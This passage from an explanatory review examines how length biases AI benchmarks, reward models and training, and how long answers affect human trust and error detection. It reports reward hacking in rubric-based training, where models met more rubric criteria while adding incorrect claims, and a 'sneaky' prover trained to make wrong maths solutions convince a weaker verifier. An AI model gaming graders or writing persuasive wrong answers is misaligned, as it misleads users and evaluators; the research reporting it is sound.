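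The reported length penalty is small compared with the value of a criterion. If a rubric has ten equal criteria, each is worth 10 points out of 100, and meeting one more offsets the penalty for about 3,400 extra characters. The exhaustive answer about the burn, at roughly 2,400 characters, would drop from 90 to 88.8, still well above the focused answer's 60. Pure padding would lower a model's score, but a long list of things that might be relevant would often still raise it.

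Published comparisons often leave out the raw scores. Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI products, lists adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. Without raw scores and average answer lengths, readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 scored lower than Fable 5 because its answers covered less or because they were longer.

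### Broad scales and exam marking schemes

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether judges with rubrics favour longer answers. In the first, *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. The same models then marked each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and ranked all eight answers to each question.

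Longer answers did better when the researchers compared answers to the same question graded by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a rubric score 0.59 higher. In simulated patient consultations, the improvement in rank ranged from 1.66 places when the judges saw two turns of conversation to 3.00 when they saw six.

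These scales don't specify what a complete answer to a particular question contains, so the judge has to decide that alone, much as in a pairwise comparison. When the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions without any criteria, they put 91.5% of pairs in the same order as they had with the criteria.

Ansari and colleagues leave open whether the longer answers did better because of useful detail, unnecessary words or both, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. They also cite an experiment in which long responses kept their high scores even when paired with unrelated questions. Covering more of the rubric can't explain that result, because an answer to a different question shouldn't meet any of the criteria.

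The second study, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), used exam marking schemes and 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Most of the questions had an official answer. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered at three levels of reasoning effort, and the same six configurations marked all the answers.

Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. The typical rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on the judge. But Luna's answers averaged 0.868 of full marks at about 230 characters, and Sonnet's averaged only slightly more, 0.875, at about 520.

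### How length can track quality without earning marks

A hypothetical example shows how Lin's two results can both be true. A terse writer and a wordy writer each answer the same question three times. An answer gets full marks if it makes every required point and half marks if it makes half of them.

| Writer | Characters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terse | 160 | 0.5 |
| Terse | 250 | 1 |
| Terse | 260 | 1 |
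| Wordy | 400 | 0.5 |
| Wordy | 600 | 1 |
| Wordy | 620 | 1 |

Each writer's incomplete answer is their shortest, because making more points takes more words. Length and score therefore have a positive rank correlation of about 0.41 across all six answers. But both writers average 0.83, although the wordy one uses about 2.4 times as much text. The wordy writer uses more words for each point, and the judge gives credit only for the points made.

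Lin calls this an aggregation reversal, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups removes or reverses a pattern found within them. Luna's results support the explanation. Its average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, its 234-character answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's 538-character ones.

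The correlation may also have a simpler cause. Lin added a blank answer sheet to check that the judges would give it zero, which they always did. Six answers with full marks plus one blank answer would by themselves produce a rank correlation of about 0.61 between length and score. Lin doesn't say whether the reported correlation includes the blank sheet. If it does, much of the correlation exists only because an empty answer is short and scores zero.

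The comparison between Luna and Sonnet doesn't test padding directly either, because they are different models. Sonnet's answers could have been slightly weaker in content but gained a little from their length, leaving the averages equal.

The questions also limit how far the result applies. Sixteen of the 24 questions had official answers, and no human examiner marked the models' work. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another, so they provide little evidence about the effect of length, even though one might expect length to matter most in essays.

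### Essays marked by people and by a model

Human markers may favour length too. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared human scores for student essays with scores from several open models. For the model that agreed best with people, Llama-3.1-70B from 2024, they also measured how closely scores followed word count:

| Essays | What the graders scored | Human correlation | Model correlation |
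| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASAP 2.0 | overall quality | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | content, organisation, language | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | cohesion and five language skills | 0.18 | 0.33 |

On ASAP 2.0, a set of persuasive essays by American school students, the model's scores correlated less with length than the human scores did. Kucia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model followed the rubric more strictly and avoided a human tendency to confuse length with quality. But students who write more have often developed their arguments further, so the human markers may have been rewarding better essays. The model also agreed only moderately with the human scores, and more random error in a grader's marks weakens their correlation with length even if the grader gives length the same weight.

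The other two sets of essays don't support the idea that length has little effect on the model's scores. On ELLIPSE, graders scored mostly language skills such as grammar and vocabulary, which a longer essay needn't display better. Human scores there correlated only weakly with length, and the model's correlated more strongly. The correlation between score and length ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 for people, depending on what they were marking, and from 0.33 to 0.47 for the model. Perhaps length raised the model's scores somewhat whatever the task, but raised people's scores mainly when they were judging the essay as a whole.

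### What makes padding cost points

An official answer gives the judge a standard for deciding which parts of a reply matter. Lin tested this by re-marking the answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed the scores or the judges' agreement. Also removing the official answer raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. It also reduced the share of score variation that came from real differences between answers, rather than from the choice of judge, from 88.8% to 62.8%.

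Lin didn't measure whether longer answers gained more once the official answer was removed, but the result fits the contrast with Ansari and colleagues, whose judges had general scales and no reference answer. Longer descriptions of the standard don't reliably make up for a missing reference answer. When Kucia and colleagues replaced bare labels with full descriptions of each level, Llama-3.1-70B agreed more closely with people on overall essay quality but less closely on most of the separate skills.

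Many requests for advice have no single right answer, so comparing a reply with a reference answer isn't enough to grade it. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, uses criteria with weights from −20 to 20, so a reply can lose points for what it adds. When physicians revise the criteria, they look for problems such as unsupported diagnoses and unsafe recommendations. Zhao and colleagues go further and give no points for a case if the reply contains a safety-critical error.

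Such a rule can make a long answer risky. The focused reply about the burn scores 6 points, and the 20 extra sentences would add 1.8 points on average. If each extra sentence has a 1% chance of containing an error that cancels the whole score, the expected score is about 6.4, only slightly more than the focused reply earns. With a 2% chance, it falls to about 5.2, and the model would score higher on average by giving only the focused reply.

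However, negative criteria don't penalize harmless padding, such as a correct paragraph on the history of burn treatment, unless one of them deducts points for irrelevance or length. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested also seldom made the listed safety errors, so the risk of a zero would rarely have discouraged longer answers.

A length adjustment penalizes harmless text but, like length control in pairwise comparisons, it penalizes text that the reader needs by the same amount. When the penalty equals the average gain from writing more, as in the adjustment by Zhao and colleagues, extra text lowers a model's score if it meets fewer criteria than average and raises the score if it meets more. Both the gain and the penalty depend on the rubric's criteria, so the adjustment can't correct for criteria that the reader never needed.

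## Studies of how training changes output length

A grader that favours long replies affects only the score unless a developer trains a model on its judgements, in which case this bias can also change how the model writes. Most of the evidence comes from small open models that researchers trained themselves.

### How a reward model learns to favour length

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chat models, has three steps:

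1. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Some datasets use a substitute, such as upvotes on a website.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score, to score the chosen reply in each pair above the rejected one.
3. The chat model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model from drifting too far from its starting point.

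In step 2, the reward model learns to use length as a shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three sets of preference data and found that the preferred reply was the longer one in 56% to 63% of pairs. That tendency is mild, and people may have had good reasons for it, but a small reward model has trouble learning whether a reply is correct and can easily detect how long it is. The study's reward models gave the two replies nearly equal scores in most pairs. When they strongly favoured one, it was usually the longer one, even in pairs where the shorter reply was preferred.

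In step 3 the chat model learns only from the scores. If adding a paragraph raises the score more reliably than correcting a mistake, training will teach the model to add paragraphs.

### How much of the reward came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on each of three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote two replies, one when prompted for a good answer and one when prompted for a bad one.

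| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal training | Win rate after training on length alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, researchers in one study sorted replies into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so almost all of the gain came from a shift to longer replies.

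The 2% is rough because few replies from before and after training fell into the same length bands. When Singhal and colleagues kept the model closer to its starting point, replies grew only to 120 tokens and the share not due to length was 15%. The part "due to length" also includes the effect of anything else that came with longer replies, such as more information, so it isn't all padding.

The last column comes from a test that dropped the reward model and rewarded replies only for being close to a target length. A panel of model judges compared the replies with those of the untrained model, and the results were almost as good as with normal training. The judges may have favoured length too, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight replies from the untrained model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the model trained on length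 alone averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Rewarding length apparently changed what the model wrote as well as how much, perhaps by making its replies more descriptive.

Training on preferences doesn't have to lengthen replies. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the preference data so that longer and shorter replies won equally often. On Stack, a chat model trained with the resulting reward model averaged 148 tokens per reply, fewer than before preference training, and beat the normally trained one in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, however, rebalancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, which suggests that the original reward model had learned little besides length.

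### Taking length out of the reward

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, corrected the scores of existing reward models without retraining them. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

score = quality + bonus(length).

One way to correct for length bias is to estimate the bonus a reply gets for its length from the average score of replies of similar length, then subtract it. Suppose replies of 300 words average 2.0 and replies of 100 words average 1.4. Before the correction, a 300-word reply that scores 2.1 beats a 100-word reply that scores 1.7. After it, their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the short reply wins.

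Across 33 reward models, the typical correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two replies, accuracy rose by an average of 3.1 points. Huang and colleagues also used original and corrected scores to train two chat models by direct preference optimization. These are the results with one of the two reward models they tried:

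| Chat model | Characters per reply | Length-controlled win rate | Average on eight benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, before training | 1,967 | 23.9 | 62.7 |
| Original scores | 2,404 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Corrected scores | 1,867 | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, before training | 1,521 | 47.0 | 63.7 |
| Original scores | 2,365 | 62.8 | 58.9 |
| Corrected scores | 1,798 | 69.5 | 60.8 |

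Training with the original scores made replies 22% longer for Llama and 55% longer for Gemma. Correcting the scores removed all of the growth for Llama and about two-thirds of it for Gemma. Performance also fell after training on eight benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, that mostly have right-or-wrong answers, and it fell further with the original scores. So the longer replies got better ratings from a model judge, but the models did not become more accurate.

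Like length control on AlpacaEval, the correction can take away credit that longer replies deserve. The win rates in the table already adjust for length, so they also favor a method that keeps replies short.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, later applied the correction to five reward models and again found almost no correlation between length and score across all AlpacaEval replies. But training compares replies to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest models favoured shorter replies after the correction. For three of the four, this new preference was stronger than the one the correction was meant to remove.

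Newer reward models may not need the correction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, had a model lengthen them from about 171 words to 477, and checked how often reward models preferred each version to a wrong solution. An older reward model picked the correct solution far more often when it was long. Several recent ones picked it less often when it was long, probably because their developers overcorrected when selecting training data to remove the preference for length. The length shortcut that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 can therefore now favor either longer or shorter answers.

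### Long wrong answers and an averaging error

Reasoning models get much of their training on problems with checkable answers, where a program awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the reward model and its bias toward length, but outputs still grew longer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, this way, and many people took its increasingly long outputs as a sign that it was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that part of the growth could come from a flaw in the training formula.

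The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It compares each answer's reward with the group's average, so right answers get a positive value and wrong ones a negative value. It then divides that value by the number of tokens in the answer:

weight per token = value of the answer / number of tokens.

A wrong answer with a value of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long and −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly, and wrong answers tend to get longer. A right answer with a value of +1 gets +0.01 per token over 100 tokens and +0.001 over 1,000, so training favours short right answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a separate analysis, supports this account. It reports that a similar method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong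 answers than when it trained on right answers alone.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five open-source programs for PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from the first stage of training, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of the GRPO training formula, divides by a constant instead of by the reply's length. It also drops the division by the spread of rewards within each group. When a small Qwen model was trained on competition mathematics with both versions, replies under the original formula kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. The correction limited this growth and made wrong answers on five test sets much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

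The flaw doesn't explain all of the growth, since replies also lengthened at first under the corrected formula. R1-Zero's right answers on 500 mathematics problems were about eight times as long as those of the model it started from (4,965 characters against 621), although the flaw favours short right answers. A model starts each answer before it is clear whether the answer will be right, so training that favours long wrong answers could lengthen right ones too. But longer reasoning may also have solved more problems, and the gain in accuracy would then explain some of the growth.

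A larger model trained with Dr. GRPO averaged 51.4% on the five mathematics test sets with at most 3,000 tokens per reply. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's long reasoning averaged 28.5% under that limit, which didn't leave it enough room to finish. It averaged 54.7% with 8,000 tokens.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, lists Dr. GRPO among the standard fixes, so the flaw may have little effect on current models.

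### Penalties for length

Long outputs are expensive, so researchers have developed many ways to shorten them. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes penalizing length as a primary strategy. Commercial developers have the same reason to penalize length, but these published research methods don't show how often they do.

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. If a right answer scores 1 before the penalty and each token subtracts 0.001, a right answer of 1,200 tokens scores −0.2 and a wrong answer of 10 tokens scores −0.01, so the model does better by guessing. *HMPO* (2026) avoids this by multiplying a score for correctness by a score for brevity, so a wrong answer scores zero however short it is. *LACONIC* (2026) instead sets a token budget. It kept a small mathematics model's average length near budgets of 1,000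 to 2,000 tokens, and matched or beat earlier length-control methods while using fewer tokens.

A length penalty can also do damage that a single benchmark won't show. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model, varying how much they subtracted from the reward for each 100 tokens. The strongest penalty cut the average reply from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy didn't change on MMLU, which is multiple choice, but it fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right.

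Without the length penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the drop in accuracy and the rise in confidence. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty shifted the training pressure from writing at length to sounding sure. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" use tokens, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already give lower scores to correct answers that contain them. This explains the rise in confidence better than the drop in accuracy, and the experiment covers only one small model. But a reader would be worse off with these shorter replies, because they were more often wrong and gave less warning that they might be.

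### Dense prose in newer models

Length penalties may also make sentences harder to read. Clark and colleagues, who proposed that pressure to save tokens leads models to pack too much into too few words, collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were large recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and five were small open ones. The collection has three parts:

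- 120 casual conversations on ten topics, such as getting a first dog, with another model playing the user
- 45 sessions in which the nine large models fixed bugs in real software projects and explained their changes
- 980 essays on seven school assignments

They then counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading. The examples below are from the models' replies:

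| Feature | Example | Why it can slow a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare word combinations | "internet advice glosses over" | The next word is hard to predict |
| Long distance between related words | "had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims" | The reader must remember "had" until "claims" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks where the clause begins |
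| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun |
| A thing doing what people or animals do | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | The reader expects a living subject |

All nine large models used rare word combinations and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than people did. In conversation, most also placed related words farther apart and used more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that".

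The human texts are imperfect comparisons. For rare word combinations and lifeless subjects, only the essays have a human baseline. American school students wrote the baseline essays, though Clark and colleagues kept only the high-scoring ones, and a large model would probably use a wider vocabulary than a teenager. For conversation, the baseline is film subtitles, which are mostly short spoken lines.

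To avoid this problem, Clark and colleagues made a second comparison by translating each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The difficult features became less common, so simpler wording was usually available. Translation software tends to simplify any text, but it changed the small Llama models' text little. In the Olmo family of open models, the effect was smallest in the version without chat training, larger in the chat version and largest in the reasoning version. This pattern suggests that something in later training causes the effect, but it doesn't show that length penalties are responsible.

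To test the effect of a length penalty, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into single sentences. The reward was 1 for a correct sentence, minus a penalty for each token. Many of the events allowed two wordings that differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". People use both, and tend to include "that" when the next words are harder to predict. Without the penalty, different training runs led to different patterns of use. With any penalty, and nothing holding the model near its starting point, every run produced a model that used the shorter wording almost every time.

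The habit spread to similar phrases that weren't in the training data, such as "sure the door was locked". It spread to only one of four less similar constructions ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only when nothing held the model near its starting point. The experiment, which Clark and colleagues present as a proof of concept, shows that a length penalty can push a model away from human habits without any instruction to write densely. They couldn't observe how Claude or GPT was trained, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same thing happened to those models. It also doesn't establish that a penalty produces stacked nouns and lifeless subjects, and they didn't time anyone reading the models' text.

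Still, a shorter text is not always easier to understand. "Fixed dry-run hook install state leak" takes six words. "A dry run used to install hooks by mistake. It no longer does" takes 13, but most people will understand it sooner. A developer who knows the code might prefer the first version, but judging by word count alone would make it the better version for every reader. A reply can also be both dense and too long if it packs every sentence tightly and includes twice as many points as the reader needs.

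Developers can apparently reduce density and still produce capable models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, though the difference was clear in only eight.

### Did developers lengthen outputs because of benchmarks?

These experiments support the claim that training on preferences makes answers longer. It did so in several open models, and changing the reward reduced or removed the effect. But the rewards came from preference datasets, not public benchmarks. In training on problems with checkable answers, the reward was similar to a benchmark score and did not depend on length, and at least part of the increase in length came from an averaging error.

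Training on rubrics is closer to optimising for a benchmark. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines collections of rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After training, models met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, but they met only 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding faults, down from 51.6%. Replies also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These results would be expected if training exploited the coverage effect, but the analysis is correlational and doesn't establish that the rubrics caused the extra length.

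None of these studies documents a developer making its public model wordier to gain a higher score. The closest case is Meta's customised Llama 4 entry on LMArena, which wasn't the version it released. Even without rankings, developers have a reason to train on human preferences, because they want people to like their products. The same preference for fuller answers could therefore lengthen replies and raise leaderboard scores without the leaderboard causing either.

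## Experiments with people who read and use the answers

Training that makes replies longer harms users only if the extra text slows them down, makes errors harder to notice or leads them to trust answers they should doubt. Researchers have measured all three effects in people, but the answers they compared usually differed in much more than length. An experiment on trust comes closest to isolating the effect of length.

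### Longer explanations and trust

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 English speakers in the United States, most without expertise in the subjects covered. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now at least two years old.

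For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the confidence and length of the explanations. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and it gave its reasons at length, briefly or not at all. The long explanations came from prompts that didn't mention length. The table shows the typical number of words in each kind of reply.

| Model | Long | Short | No reasons |
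| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 24 | 9 |

People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in answers with short ones, and least confident when the model gave no reasons. But the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could easily be chance. The same measure was 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw.

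Suppose a model answers five out of ten questions correctly, and a reader acts on any answer they think is at least 70% likely to be right and checks the rest elsewhere. With short explanations, the reader thinks each answer is 60% likely to be right, so they check all ten. If long explanations raise that estimate to 75%, the reader will act on all ten answers, including the five wrong ones.

The harm from long explanations depends on how often the model is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models ranged from unsure to confident, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A current model gets far more everyday questions right, so when a long explanation makes a reader trust it more, that trust may better match the model's accuracy. The long explanations also gave more reasons than the short ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether people responded to the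 reasons or to the length.

Participants had much less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". In the experiment, these phrases were unrelated to the model's internal probability. When the researchers looked only at the cases where the two happened to match, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy. Short, accurate statements of uncertainty therefore seem to do more than long explanations to help people judge when to trust an answer.

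Even so, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to find a better one.

A smaller experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. The experiment compared having an explanation with having none, so it doesn't show whether a shorter explanation would have made people less confident.

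Other kinds of text can make people overconfident too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true after being given a model's explanation, passages retrieved from other sources, both or neither. People who had any of this help were too confident in their wrong judgements. But those who read only the model's explanations were less confident than those who read the retrieved passages, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

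### Programmers looking for errors

Long answers could also make errors harder to notice. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. They found errors in 52% of its answers and unnecessary text in 77%. Of the answers with unnecessary text, 46% repeated the question or another part of the answer, 33% gave unneeded background and 22% included irrelevant text. ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens, only about a quarter longer than the accepted human answers, which averaged 214.

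The researchers then showed both kinds of answer, in the same format, to 12 programmers, 11 of whom were students. The participants had 20 minutes and could search the web and run the code, but they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of them said that ChatGPT's logical, comprehensive explanations had made them believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise.

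The programmers preferred the human-written answers 65% of the time and rated them more correct, more concise and more useful. Voters on public comparison sites, by contrast, tended to choose longer replies. But the programmers had time to test the answers, and the human answers were more often right, so the result doesn't show that the programmers preferred brevity.

When participants did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. That high rate partly reflects the questions Kabir and colleagues chose for this part of the study. ChatGPT's answers to five of the eight were wrong, so someone who picked among its answers at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time.

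No participant saw a shortened version of a ChatGPT answer, so the experiment can't show whether the extra text hid the errors. In the larger set of 517 answers, irrelevant text was more common when ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, when asked about the difference between public, private and protected access in Java, it defined several related concepts but never explained the difference. In that case the misunderstanding produced the extra text, and cutting it would still have left the difference unexplained. But answers to the most popular questions were more likely to contain unnecessary text than answers to the least popular ones (84% compared with 72%) and also more likely to be free of errors (55% compared with 42%). ChatGPT was probably trained on more text about the popular topics, so it could say more about them and get more of it right.

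### Replies to patients

In medical messaging, evaluators can prefer a reply that doesn't save time for the people who work with it. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) compared replies from physicians and ChatGPT, again running on GPT-3.5, to 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers. Three health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing who had written them. They preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52.

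The longer replies also differed greatly in content and tone. In one exchange, someone who had splashed bleach in an eye asked about the risk of going blind. The physician wrote that the person would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot explained how to rinse the eye, said to do it for at least 15 minutes and listed the symptoms that call for a doctor. It answered the question about blindness only at the end. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply. Most of its length was useful, and the instructions on rinsing are a good reason to prefer it.

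In another exchange, about a blow to the head, the physician replied with a short list of warning signs. The evaluators gave the list a higher average score for quality than the chatbot's reply (4.67 out of 5 against 4.33), but they all preferred the chatbot's reply, which they rated far more empathetic. The list may have been more useful to someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

The evaluators were members of the research team, and no patients took part. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* reports that a large group of online participants also rated chatbot replies higher for quality and empathy. Those replies contained more medical information, more emotional support and more encouragement to follow up, so the participants weren't rewarding length alone. Longer medical replies don't always do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice about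 medicines, physicians did better than ChatGPT, although their typical reply was 77 words long and ChatGPT's was 186.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, measured time instead of preference. In 2023, a health system in San Diego began showing physicians AI-drafted replies beside some patient messages. GPT-4 wrote the drafts, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive the drafts immediately or three weeks later. They also compared the volunteers with 70 other physicians who never received drafts.

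| Measure | Typical value before | Estimated change with drafts | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time before starting a reply | about 26 seconds | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time writing the reply | about 70 seconds | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply | 214 to 276 characters | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

The physicians spent about six more seconds reading, probably because they had to read a draft as well as the patient's message. They spent about four fewer seconds writing, but that difference could be due to chance. Many still liked the drafts as a compassionate starting point.

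A typical reply was only about 40 to 50 characters longer. The system also supplied a sentence of roughly 90 characters disclosing that part of the message was generated automatically, which could explain much of the increase if the count included it. Physicians shortened some drafts and lengthened others. One cut a 103-word draft about elbow pain to 59 words and advised an examination before any X-ray, while another expanded a draft from 160 words to 173 by adding details about a prescription.

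Later studies found a similar pattern. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found that clinicians at a hospital outside the English-speaking world wrote faster when they used a draft, but longer reading times cancelled out the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and the time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt their workload had fallen.

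These trials compare having a draft with having none. A 50-word draft might save time where a 150-word one doesn't, but physicians would still have to read and check it. The preference studies and the time studies don't contradict each other, because a patient could benefit from a fuller reply that took the physician a few seconds longer. Measuring that benefit would require following patients to see whether they understood the advice and acted on it.

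### Reasoning that people can check

Visible reasoning should help readers catch errors if they can follow it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose at first, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Eventually the solutions reached the maximum length and accuracy dropped.

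Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each of a series of solutions from different stages of training was correct. Seventy-five people took part in the full set of tests and made nearly 16,000 judgements. They judged solutions from the start of training reliably but were slower and less accurate on later ones. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was worst on problems the model often got wrong, where readers most need to be able to check the answer.

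This is good evidence that training for accuracy can make answers harder to use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the solutions became longer and more garbled at the same time. The time limit also put long solutions at a disadvantage. Readers given ten minutes might have coped with the extra text, though probably not with the garbling.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a form of training meant to keep solutions easy to check. It repeats these steps:

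1. A much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions, so the same tricks are less likely to work next time.

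After several rounds of training, people could check the helpful solutions about as well as the starting model's, and the model solved more problems. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax.

The easy-to-check solutions weren't especially short. One of OpenAI's examples asks how old Shawna's father is if he is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is three. The starting model gives two brief lines of working. The solution from the fifth round uses about three times as many words and states each fact from the question before using it. If that example is typical, the extra words added little work for the checkers, because each one was easy to compare with the question.

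The choice of verifier also mattered. When the verifier was trained with about a ten-thousandth of the computation used for the large model, one solution began with sentence after sentence about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then got the answer wrong. The researchers can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but a grader too weak to follow the mathematics may reward text that only sounds like an explanation.

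In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the reasoning that is best for training a model is also the clearest to people. They trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using four kinds of reasoning text: the original reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, summaries of it in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and traces without shortcuts that a program built from the relevant facts. R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, and the program's traces were among the least effective.

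The researchers also recruited 25 people to rate each kind of text on a five-point scale. Their ratings ran almost the other way:

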